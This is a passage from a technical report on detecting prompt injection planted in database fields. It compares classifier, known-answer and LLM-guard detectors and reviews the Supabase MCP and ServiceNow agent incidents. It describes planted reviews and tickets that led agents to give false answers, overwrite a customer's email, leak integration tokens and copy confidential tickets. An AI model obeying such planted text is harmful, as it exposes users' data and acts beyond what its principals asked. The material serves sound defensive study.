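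Extraction looks better here only because it works well when the injected text is at the end of a document. When fake answers were placed in the middle, attacks still succeeded 19% of the time against Llama 3 and 44% against Qwen2 7B after extraction, compared with 0.1% and 1.8% after segmentation.

Neither method noticeably reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary questions, despite DeBERTa's false alarms. With segmentation, Llama 3 answered 78.0% of questions correctly, against 77.8% without a defence. Removing a few sentences from a long article rarely removes the fact needed to answer a question.

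Stripping text does more harm in a support ticket, because the sentence most likely to look like an instruction is the customer's request, such as "Please cancel my order", and a summary without it would be useless. An operator could show staff the original beside any summary made from stripped text, so that they can notice when the request is missing.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection tests whether a text can distract a language model. The detector chooses a random string, called the secret key, and tells an LLM to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the stored field. If the key is missing from the reply, the LLM has probably followed something in the field, and the detector flags it:

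flag x if k is not in g(s + x)

Here x is the field, k the key, s the instruction to repeat the key, and g the LLM that runs the test. This LLM has no tools and its reply is used only in the test, so it does no harm if it obeys the planted text. The attacker can know the method but not the key, which can change with each scan.

An ordinary LLM makes mistakes in both directions. It may ignore a planted instruction that the application's model would follow, or lose the key because of a strange but harmless text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, fine-tuned the LLM for the test. Oddly at first sight, they made it more vulnerable to injection, so that planted text would distract it more reliably. If L is −log of the probability that the model gives to the key, training minimises:

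−(average L on planted texts) + β × (average L on clean texts)

The first term makes the key improbable after a planted instruction, the second makes it probable after clean text, and the constant β balances the two. Before each round of training, a search program looks for planted texts that the current detector would miss but the application's model would still follow, and the detector then trains on them. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, and Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.90.

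The comparison of this detector with others covers seven language tasks, with 100 clean texts for each. The fine-tuned classifier in the table is a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way on 1,000 examples made from a news dataset.

| Source of the clean texts | Flagged by fine-tuned classifier | Flagged by Prompt Guard 1 | Flagged by ordinary known-answer test | Flagged by DataSentinel |
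|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 98% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| Correcting grammar | 79% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 88% | 98% | 9% | 1% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 96% | 68% | 10% | 0% |
| Judging sentiment | 76% | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Detecting spam | 10% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Summarising | 55% | 98% | 10% | 0% |

DataSentinel missed at most 7% of planted texts from nine existing attacks, and usually none. The ordinary known-answer test missed up to 21% when a program had optimised the attack. Attacks designed to beat DataSentinel evade it more often in some cases, mainly when the planted instruction is for the same kind of task the application performs.

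Liu and colleagues report much higher false-positive rates for Prompt Guard 1 than Chen and colleagues, who found that it flagged at most 0.2% of clean documents. Liu and colleagues counted both its "injection" and "jailbreak" labels as flags, which could explain part of the gap if Chen and colleagues did not. Their texts were also short, often one sentence. Many database fields are short too, so a low false-positive rate on articles may not hold for product reviews.

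DataSentinel raised only one false alarm in 700 texts, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 false flags in a million fields. The spam task used text messages, many of which urge the reader to call a number or claim a prize. These did not distract the model, which suggests that it can tolerate some commands meant for people. Direct requests for help, such as those in tickets, would be a harder test.

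The main drawback is speed. Each check took 1.6 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.7 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter version that was nearly as accurate. Liu and colleagues consider this minor because their application's model took 15.3 seconds to answer. That is fair for one document per question, but if a query returned 50 fields, the larger model would take 80 seconds to check them one by one. The operator could join the fields into one text and check it once, but then wouldn't know which field was suspicious.

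### Reading the model's internal states

An LLM processes instructions differently from statements, and the difference is measurable before the model generates any text. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two such measurements from Llama 3.1 8B in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*.

The first is the hidden state, the vector that represents the text at some stage of processing. The team took the last token's vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, from layer 14 of the model's 32 layers. The second is a gradient, which measures how each parameter in the layer's attention part would have to change to make the model more likely to reply "Sure" to the text. The gradients differ because "Sure" is a more natural reply to an instruction than to a news report.

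A small neural network receives both measurements and decides whether the text contains an instruction. It needed only 200 training examples, half of them with planted instructions, because the LLM's processing had already extracted most of the information it needed. When the team used a version of the same LLM that had not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 74.0%, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

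The team trained the detector on Wikipedia articles with planted instructions from a public collection. On similar texts, the detector was right 99.60% of the time. On news articles with instructions from a different source, it was right 96.90% of the time, compared with 91.70% for an LLM that the team fine-tuned as a classifier. In a separate test, filtering with the detector reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 33.57% to 0.12%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now old, but the result depends mainly on the filter, which removes the text before the model receives it.

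Accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so the 96.90% is hard to interpret for a database where nearly everything is clean. It means 62 errors in 2,000 texts. If half the texts were clean, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was a missed attack, to 6.2%, if every error was a false alarm. An operator would have to measure the false-positive and miss rates separately.

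The method requires a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model for each text and a backward pass to obtain the gradients. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and suggest using the method for batch processing. Using only the hidden states would reduce the computation, since software could obtain them by running just the first 14 layers, with no backward pass. Hidden states alone gave 99.30% accuracy on similar texts and 96.20% on the news articles, less than a percentage point below the full method.

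Zhong and colleagues use attention, which measures how much each word of the model's reply draws on each token of the text. Their detector marks individual tokens as planted and can delete them while keeping the rest of the document. It needs these measurements from the application's own model, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot use it. Wen's detector can run on a separate open model, whatever model the application uses.

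At the published speeds, checking a million fields one at a time on one processor would take the following times. The two DataSentinel figures come from an older, slower processor than the A100 used for Prompt Guard, so the true gap is smaller.

| Detector | Time per field | Time for a million fields |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.02 seconds | 5 hours |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.09 seconds | 26 hours |
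| DataSentinel, 1B | 0.7 seconds | 8 days |
| DataSentinel, 7B | 1.6 seconds | 19 days |

For most companies, the 22M model is fast enough to scan every form submission and query result. DataSentinel would suit a nightly scan of new rows, or a second check on fields that a faster detector has flagged.

### Training data without database records

None of these research detectors learned from a customer database. The clean texts were encyclopaedia passages, web pages and news.

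| Detector | Clean training texts | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models by Chen and colleagues | SQuAD or TriviaQA documents | Alpaca tasks |
| DataSentinel | News sentences | A summarising task, with wording that a program optimised |
| Detector by Wen and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | A public collection of tasks |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Web text, prompts and instructions for LLMs | Known and synthetic attacks |

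Zhong and colleagues built a larger dataset, with 100,000 planted examples, but it covers 300 standard language tasks, not business records. Meta describes its data only by type, so the web text could include tickets or reviews. The test data closest to business records is Munirathinam's set of 50 documents generated from templates. An operator can't predict from any of the error rates published here how often a detector would be wrong on a column of real sales enquiries.

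Privacy is probably part of the reason, since companies can't easily publish their customers' complaints. But they can train a detector privately. Meta says fine-tuning Prompt Guard on text from a particular application improves accuracy and reduces false positives. A company could take several thousand old tickets, have staff check a sample for existing injections, and plant instructions at varying positions in some of the tickets, as Chen and colleagues did.

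The planted instructions would need more care than the clean tickets. Alpaca tasks such as writing a poem are easy to tell apart from a complaint about a late parcel, so a detector trained on them might do well in testing but miss an instruction phrased as a customer's question. The training set should also contain many genuine requests labelled as clean. The company should keep the most recent months of tickets out of training and use them to estimate the false-positive rate, because next year's customers will ask about products that the training data do not mention.

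## A second language model that inspects query results: the bookshop experiment

A company with no labelled tickets can skip training and ask a general-purpose LLM whether a piece of text contains an attack. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They had a second LLM, which they call an LLM guard, read a database's query results before the chatbot did.

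### Two planted reviews

The researchers set up an open-source online shop as a bookshop and filled it with public Amazon data on 212,404 books and 2,004,568 reviews. They added a chatbot built with GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for connecting LLMs to databases. The chatbot answered questions about the reviews, such as what the latest review's score was.

The researchers then planted two attacks, each disguised as a product review. One made the chatbot give a false answer. On a simulated job site the team had used earlier, the same kind of text made the chatbot claim there were no vacancies.

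The other review made the chatbot run further queries that replaced a customer's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The chatbot then answered the original question without mentioning the planted review. This attack needs an agent that can run several queries per question. LangChain also has a simpler version, called a chain, that runs only one.

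The team tried each attack 30 times on the job site. The false-answer attack worked every time on the chain and 60% of the time on the agent. In the remaining runs, the agent left out the planted text or listed it like any other posting. The account attack always worked on the agent. Both attacks also worked on the unprotected bookshop.

### How the guard works

When a customer asks a question, the chatbot writes an SQL query and the database runs it. The application passes the returned rows to the guard, which has no access to the database. The guard's prompt contains instructions to look for this type of attack and some examples. The guard outputs "True" for a suspected attack, and the application stops the run before the chatbot receives the rows. If the guard outputs "False", the application passes the rows to the chatbot.

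The guard has no tools, so a planted review can't make it change an email address, but the review might persuade it to answer "False". Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the original problem, and they call the guard a partial mitigation. Known-answer detection uses the same weakness to detect injected instructions, whereas here it only leads to missed attacks.

Stopping the run also means that one planted review can block every question that retrieves it. An error message may be enough for an attacker who wants to keep customers from reading about a book. The operator could quarantine the planted row and rerun the query, but would first have to find the row by checking the rows separately.

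### What the bookshop test measured

The guard stopped both attacks. The team timed ten questions, which took between 1.61 and 5.19 seconds without the guard. The guard added 0.35 to 0.51 seconds, with an average of about 0.4. The delay varied little, probably because the guard writes only one word and LangChain's standard prompt limits how many rows a query returns.

The paper gives the guard's overhead as 8% to 20%. The upper figure seems to be a share of the total time with the guard included, because even the smallest delay, 0.35 seconds, is 22% of the 1.61 seconds that the fastest question took without the guard.

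Two attacks are too few to estimate a true-positive rate, and the same people wrote the attacks and the guard's examples. The experiment also gives no false-positive rate. The database held two million real reviews, but the guard read only the rows that the test questions returned. Checking a random sample of 10,000 reviews at 0.4 seconds each would have taken little more than an hour.

### Permissions and query rewriting

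The bookshop's chatbot could initially change any table. Pedro and colleagues also tested a database role that lets the chatbot read data but not change it. With this role, the database blocks the change to the email address, whatever the planted review contains, and no software has to inspect the review. The role doesn't prevent the false answer, because the chatbot needs permission to read reviews.

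Query rewriting narrows each query to the rows the current user may see. This protects other customers' details, but reviews are public, so a planted review still reaches the chatbot. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average, about 1/200 of the time the guard took.

An operator should therefore restrict permissions first. The guard is then mainly useful for preventing false answers and for protecting chatbots that need to change records.

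### A larger test with hired attackers

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) replaced the bookshop with five open-source applications in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the version of the study presented at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They hired two security analysts to attack the applications, and the analysts got false answers from all five, including one whose code blocks every command that would change the database.

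The team then tested three versions of the guard on 60 of the texts the analysts had written to plant in a database. The team ran the test with two models, both now old.

| What the guard did | Attacks flagged, GPT-3.5 | Attacks flagged, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the rows | 55% | 98% |
| Read the rows and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Read both and wrote a sentence of reasoning before its verdict | 100% | 93% |

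GPT-3.5 did much better when it could read the user's question. A guard that scans reviews at write time or in a batch has no question to read, so a weak model would be a poor choice for it. GPT-4 did well without the question. Its score fell from 98% to 93%, but that is a difference of three texts and may be chance. Rebuff, an open-source detector that combines an LLM with pattern matching and a store of known attacks, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

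This version of the study tested for false positives, using 150 harmless query results that GPT-4 generated. The guard, which used GPT-3.5 and written reasoning, flagged none of them. That is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be about 2%, or 200 stopped answers in every 10,000 harmless questions. Real customers also write less tidily than GPT-4, so the test may not reflect how often the guard would flag their text.

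The guard caught 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, missing five. An LLM produced many of these texts by rewording the analysts' originals, so they are weaker evidence than 1,120 separate attacks would be.

The written reasoning made the guard much slower. Checking the 60 malicious texts took 147.30 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds each. The team therefore added a small DeBERTa classifier that reads each row first. If it flags something, the run stops; otherwise, the LLM reads the rows. This reduced the total to 64.15 seconds without losing any detections.

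The paper gives the new average as about 0.43 seconds per check, and *Words Become SQL*, a magazine article on the same work (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), repeats this figure. But 64.15 seconds divided by 60 texts is 1.07 seconds. The published average may be a mistake, since dividing by 150, the number of harmless results in the other test, gives 0.43.

Even 1.07 seconds is too low an estimate for normal use, because the classifier saves time only when it flags an attack. Nearly all query results are harmless, and both models have to run for those. With this model and prompt, an operator should expect a delay closer to 2.5 seconds per question.

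### Stronger models and a different response

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tested a guard that removes planted text instead of stopping the run. An ordinary LLM reads each tool result and decides whether it contains an injection. If it does, software removes the injected part by extraction, as Chen and colleagues did, but with matching that allows for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent then continues with what is left.

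The test used AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, with four styles of attack and GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Model used as the guard | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
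| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

The three newer models made few errors of either kind. GPT-3.5 did far worse here than in the test with the 60 planted texts and 150 harmless results, where it made no errors. The prompts and attacks differed between the two tests, so a perfect score on one small set is a poor predictor of results on another. Shi and colleagues also tried open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones were generally better guards. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped medium-sized models most.

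Agents with the newer guards completed more tasks under attack than an agent with no guard, because they could continue once the planted text was removed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, where a GPT-4o agent completed 61% of tasks under attack without a defence, 68% with a filter that cleans tool outputs and only 32% with a detector. The paper also notes that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no guard could bring completion to 100%.

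### A test on shop and airline records

AgentDojo's tool results include emails, calendars and bank transactions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, added records from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu planted attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write, and collected 584 records with attacks and 1,533 without. Of the published tests, this one probably comes closest to testing a detector that reads database fields.

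Liu used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as guards. He gave each model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. He scored each reply by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its first word, rather than just counting the verdicts, so that the operator has a threshold to adjust.

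| Detector | AgentDojo attacks flagged | τ-bench attacks flagged | BIPIA attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B as a guard | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a guard | 55% | 78% | 8% |
| Horizon-Labs, a trained classifier | 82% | 100% | 38% |

These are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is. At the default threshold of 0.5, the two guards flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of the harmless τ-bench records. One task can involve several records, so these flags would have stopped 9.0% and 9.6% of the harmless tasks.

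The trained classifier has only 308 million parameters and beat both guards on all three sets. An operator limited to models of 7 or 8 billion parameters would therefore do better with a good classifier than with a guard model of that size. Liu did not test a large commercial model as a guard, so these results don't contradict the much lower error rates in *PromptArmor*.

BIPIA, the set on which the guards did worst, covers emails, tables and code. Some of its attacks give the assistant an unrelated task, and some change how it answers the user's own question. Liu explains that a guard's verdict depends on the instructions in its prompt, and that the wording in this test covers some attack goals better than others. The false-answer review in the bookshop is also meant to change the assistant's answer. It contains no request for extra action, so a guard that looks for unrequested actions might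 let it through. The guard's prompt should state explicitly that text dictating the answer also counts as an attack.

### Delay and cost

Most of a guard's delay comes from generating its output. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guards that check an agent's actions rather than stored text. One wrote 78 tokens on average, including its reasons, and took 1.57 seconds per step. The other, Llama Guard 3, wrote three tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The agent itself, which used GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. A one-word verdict therefore adds little delay, although weaker models may need to write out their reasoning to be accurate.

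The detector also takes longer to read long query results. *MINE* (2026) measured a defence that runs a detector LLM over all the retrieved text, and found that one attack that greatly lengthened the text made the whole system two to three times slower. The delay in the bookshop experiment was nearly constant, but it may be longer for a query that returns hundreds of long reviews. *AttriGuard* (2026) also found noticeably higher delays on AgentDojo for *PromptArmor* and other defences that call an extra LLM.

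If each question returns 50 reviews of 200 tokens each and the guard's model costs $2 per million tokens, reading the reviews costs 2 cents per question, or $200 for 10,000 questions. The chatbot has to read the same reviews, so a guard that uses the same model roughly doubles the cost of reading them. The small version of Prompt Guard 2 would cost about $3 for the same 10,000 questions at Groq's listed price.

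A shop could avoid repeated checks by scanning each review once, when the customer submits it. One guard running at the same speed as in the bookshop experiment would need about nine days to check the two million existing reviews one by one.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes asking the second LLM for data instead of a verdict. The LLM extracts only what the agent needs, in a fixed format and subject to logical checks, and the agent never receives the rest. For the bookshop question about the latest review's score, software could accept a number from 1 to 5 and reject anything else. A planted review might still change the number, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the agent. The method helps much less with another of the ten questions, which asked what people generally say about a product, because the answer has to be free text.

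## Filters in deployed products: Supabase and ServiceNow support tickets

The bookshop guard protected a test shop, but in 2025 researchers planted instructions in support tickets on two commercial platforms whose developers were trying to stop such attacks. Supabase, which hosts databases, put warnings around query results and experimented with classifiers. ServiceNow, which sells help-desk software, had built-in protection against prompt injection.

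### The Supabase demonstration

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that runs database queries, and the application containing the model calls them. Supabase's server lets a coding assistant work directly on a developer's database. Microsoft had already published guidelines on this type of risk in April 2025, in *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP*.

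The security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a sample support system that summer. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the steps. An attacker files a ticket that contains instructions for the assistant. Later, a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. Cursor reads the planted ticket, opens a private table of integration tokens (secret keys that let programs use other services) and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

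Cursor could open that table because it was using a privileged database role that is exempt from row-level security. Supabase databases can use this set of rules to control which rows each user may read or change. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible because the rules applied to ordinary users but not to the assistant's role.

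Supabase says no customer had reported a data leak through MCP by September 2025. A theft could still have gone unnoticed, although this attack leaves the stolen tokens visible in the ticket. Supabase also says the weakness comes from how LLMs interact with tools and is not specific to MCP. A co-founder of General Analysis said it could be found in most common uses of MCP. Willison points out that most such attacks need a user to combine several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server alone gave the assistant private data, untrusted text and a way to pass data to the attacker.

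### Pattern scanning and warnings

General Analysis advised developers to scan data for imperative verbs, fragments of SQL and common injection triggers before the assistant receives it. A small wrapper around the MCP server could run this scan and flag or strip risky text.

Such a scan would probably have caught the planted ticket, which contained commands addressed to the assistant by name and mentioned a database table. It would also have flagged many legitimate tickets, as the word list from the Hasso Plattner Institute would. A narrower rule could look for the names of AI assistants and private tables, which customers seldom have a reason to mention, but it would miss instructions without those names.

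The scan would also have to cover tables other than the ticket table. A coding assistant can query any table its role allows, and customers also enter their own names, company names and delivery addresses.

General Analysis has since released a tool of this kind. The entry *MCP Guardrail* in Smithery's directory of MCP servers describes it as a single interface to several servers, with AI moderation against prompt injection. General Analysis therefore has an interest in recommending filters, though it offers this one free under an open-source licence.

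Supabase first tried labelling query results. Its server wraps each result in a warning that tells the model not to follow any commands the result contains. Supabase tested the warning on less capable models, which are easier to mislead, and one of its engineers reported that the published attacks stopped working even on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. The company also experimented with LLM classifiers to identify dangerous content.

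In September 2025, Supabase wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and that such guardrails were not enough on their own. It gave no detection rates, so an operator can't tell whether one attack in ten still got through or one in a thousand. The engineer's report is encouraging about attacks that Supabase had already seen, but it is weak evidence about new ones.

### The 99% objection

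Willison (2025) objects to filters more generally. In a September 2025 post, he writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. He was responding to an article in *The Economist*, which argued that AI engineers should work like the builders of Victorian England, who made structures stronger than necessary and added redundancy because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison mostly agrees that software built on LLMs needs tolerances and redundancy, but he does not think this approach is appropriate for security.

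Suppose each new planted ticket has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. The chance that at least one of n tickets succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^n

This gives 63% for 100 tickets and 95% for 300, which an attacker could send through an anonymous web form in an afternoon. But real attempts are not independent. Resending the same text doesn't help if the detector always gives it the same score, and an attacker who learns from failures can have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives.

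One good reply to this objection is that many people who plant injections are not persistent, as the web surveys by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues suggest, and a filter that stops copied phrases removes much of that traffic. Another is that failed attempts leave evidence. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would set off 99 alarms on average before the first success, and an operator who reviews the alarms could close the form or block the sender. The alarms don't help if nobody reviews them, or if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the detector.

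Supabase's reply is defence in depth, which combines several imperfect protections. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks and a developer who has to approve each action misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past both. But a planted request that resembles ordinary work may get past the filter and the developer for the same reason, and the combined miss rate could then be close to 1%. This is the main weakness of the comparison with Victorian iron, since a bridge builder has to allow for bad batches of metal but not for an attacker looking for the weakest joint.

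Willison is right that a filter can't justify giving an agent access that would be unacceptable without one. If stolen tokens would ruin the company, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a poor reason to let a ticket-reading assistant open the token table. The filter is still useful when an assistant has to read tickets, as long as the company also limits what the assistant can do.

### Restricting the agent

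Willison recommends removing one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and he considers the attacker's way of getting data out the easiest to remove. Supabase's read-only mode blocks that route in the demonstrated attack, because the assistant can no longer write tokens into a ticket. Willison still sees an enormous risk in connecting even a read-only server to a private database. Supabase also calls prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode, since a misled model can still retrieve and display private data. Another tool, such as email or a web browser, could then send the data out.

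Supabase also recommends that developers approve each tool call manually. It warns that developers will tire of this and may start approving everything, and that part of a request may be off screen.

Supabase most strongly advises developers never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records that a business runs on. It recommends using a development database, a separate test branch or an anonymised dataset instead. Supabase admits that many solo developers have no such environments and build directly on the live database, with no security team to stop them. A copy of the live database could still contain the planted ticket and the real tokens, so somebody has to replace the secrets and decide how to handle free text.

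For companies that control the whole application, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design in which one model reads untrusted data but can't act, and a second model controls the actions without reading that data. The design must strictly limit what passes between them, because a free-text summary of a ticket could carry an attacker's instruction from the first model to the second.

A help desk has to read live tickets, so the advice about production data doesn't help its developers. They can still narrow the agent's permissions and scan what it reads.

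### A wrapper that holds back suspicious results

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* describes mcp-context-protector, a working version of the wrapper idea. The security company released it as a beta and still listed it in July 2026. The program is itself an MCP server that sits between the application and another server, so every message between them passes through it, and neither needs new code.

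Trail of Bits built the wrapper mainly to guard against malicious servers, which can hide instructions in their tool descriptions that a model reads before it calls any tool. The wrapper blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions, then saves the approved version. If a tool's description changes, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves the change. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. This works because descriptions change rarely, but a ticket table gets new text all day, so comparing it with an approved copy would be useless.

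The wrapper can optionally scan tool responses, including the rows that a database query returns. It has built-in support for LlamaFirewall, Meta's toolkit for protecting AI agents, which includes the Prompt Guard 2 classifier. Developers can connect another detector by writing a short adapter.

If the detector flags a response, the wrapper quarantines it, keeping it from the model until a person approves it. The wrapper also sends the application an error message explaining the quarantine. The user then opens the wrapper from the command line and reads the response. If it is harmless, the user marks it as safe, and the application can retrieve the original through a special release tool.

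This procedure is sensible for one developer but would be awkward for a busy help desk. The wrapper holds back the whole response, so one suspicious ticket in a list of 50 also delays the other 49. As with the bookshop guard, every later query that returns the ticket may trigger another alert unless the operator quarantines the row.

The wrapper can also make planted text easier to see. An attacker can hide words from a reviewer with the special codes that terminals use to change colours or move the cursor. Each code begins with an invisible character, which the wrapper replaces with the letters "ESC" to make the code visible and harmless. The replacement is automatic when a user reviews a server's configuration and optional elsewhere.

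Trail of Bits acknowledges that an MCP server doesn't receive the conversation between the user and the model, so the wrapper cannot judge whether a response suits the user's request. This rules out AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that examines an agent's full message history for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. The missing context could worsen a weak detector's performance, as it did in the larger test by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues for the GPT-3.5 guard that read only the rows.

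The other limit is alert fatigue. Trail of Bits warns that people who must approve frequent server changes may miss signs of an attack or stop using the tool, and recommends that security engineers review such changes centrally. False alarms on tickets would probably cause the same problem faster, because tickets arrive more often than software updates. Trail of Bits reports no error rates for the response scan.

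### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist platform includes several AI agents that can ask each other for help. One might categorise tickets while another edits records. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested whether text in a ticket could exploit this cooperation to harm the company using the platform.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and as that user filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. According to AppOmni, the instructions told any agent reading the ticket to copy another ticket's description into it before finishing its task, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone. An administrator then asked the categorising agent to handle the ticket. That agent could not edit records, so it recruited one that could. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents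 into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout the test. The test shows that a ticket could get past the protection and cause real harm, but one successful ticket is not enough to estimate its miss rate. AppOmni does not describe how the protection works or say whether it logged a warning.

The wording may help explain why. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, based on an early 2026 interview with Costello, paraphrases the planted line as an order to ignore previous instructions, which a signature would catch. The version in AppOmni's own report contains no such order and presents the copying as a step the agent must complete before its normal task. Support staff often ask each other to copy details from a related ticket, so the mention of AI agents would be a better clue than the request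 to copy.

The access rules did not help because a Now Assist agent normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it, in this case the administrator, who could read both tickets. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records.

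ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation and, as AdExchanger reports, emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, but left the feature on by default. The feature is useful because specialised agents that cooperate can handle larger jobs than any one of them. But a user obtained text that the access rules were supposed to withhold, and that isn't acceptable even if each step was intended. Costello thinks customers should have to switch the feature on themselves, which seems a reasonable compromise.

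AppOmni's advice is mostly about configuration:

- Tools that change records or send email should run in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action.
- Administrators should leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. It is off by default.
- Each team of agents should contain only those needed for one task. By default, ServiceNow groups agents on the same channel into a team and lets them find each other.

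Grouping the agents into small teams would not have stopped the categorising agent from following the ticket's instructions, but that agent would have had no record-editing agent to call on. AdExchanger quotes Costello as saying that only human approval would fix the problem, and he accepts that this undercuts the automation customers are paying for.

AppOmni also recommends monitoring for actions that don't fit the original task, such as editing a record during a request to categorise it. It sells a product that does this, AgentGuard for ServiceNow, which it announced on 19 November. AppOmni (2025) claims that AgentGuard blocks prompt injections and quarantines malicious users. The reported attack does not depend on those claims, but they need independent testing before a company relies on them.

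### Scanning features that vendors now offer

Supabase still focuses on permissions. It had no hosted MCP server in September 2025 but now runs one. Supabase's documentation recommends read-only access and limiting the assistant to one project. Developers can also switch groups of tools on or off. In read-only mode, queries run under a database account that cannot change data, and the server disables 11 other tools that could make changes. The documentation describes no scanner for the content of query results.

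These restrictions also depend on the address a developer uses to connect. Supabase fills in both recommended settings when a developer copies the address from its dashboard, but the basic example in the documentation has neither. Without a project setting, the assistant can reach every project in the account.

Google Cloud's Model Armor service scans the content of MCP tool calls and responses. Google's Cloud SQL database service supports it, but administrators have to enable it for their project. Google Cloud tells administrators who must keep data in a particular region to set up compliant log storage before enabling it. Where the logs are stored matters for support tickets because they can contain personal information.

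Model Armor does not cover every Google MCP server. Administrators can set minimum protections for a project, called floor settings, but Google Cloud warns that these do not apply to calls to unsupported servers. Model Armor could therefore scan one of a company's data sources but not another in the same project. Google describes the service as mitigating prompt injection rather than preventing it.

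Companies that use several vendors can scan results at a gateway, a program that handles calls between applications, models and tools. LiteLLM, one such gateway, can run a detector on the text of each MCP tool result. Operators can connect a commercial security service, write their own detector or use Presidio. Presidio finds personal data, so an operator who used it alone would not be checking tickets for planted instructions.

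Operators of the LiteLLM gateway also have to turn the scan on by default, because tool calls made during a larger request do not inherit that request's choice of detector. If a custom detector doesn't support scanning after the call, LiteLLM logs an error and skips the detector, so query results reach the model unscanned. The operator may not find out without reading the log or sending a harmless test ticket that the detector should flag.

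## False alarms: what benchmarks and base rates show

When attacks are rare, most of the fields a scanner flags are harmless, but someone still has to decide what to do with them. The number of flagged fields also depends on the text. Detectors that rarely flag ordinary requests can flag a third or more of the harmless texts that mention security or instructions.

### Ten attacks in a million fields

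As an illustration, suppose a database holds one million text fields and ten of them contain a planted instruction. That is close to the rate on web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about eight pages with injections per million, but a particular company's rate could be far higher or lower. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags nine of the attacks and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless fields:

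precision = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flag in 1,100 is an attack. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to 0.1%. For half of the flags to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

Public benchmarks are too small to confirm a false-alarm rate below nine in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, a detector would have to check about 330,000 harmless texts without flagging any. The test sets described below each contain between a few hundred and about 2,000 harmless texts. An operator can measure the rate better using its company's old records, which are numerous and almost all harmless.

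A second detector can recheck whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first's.

| Stage | Attacks | Harmless fields | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
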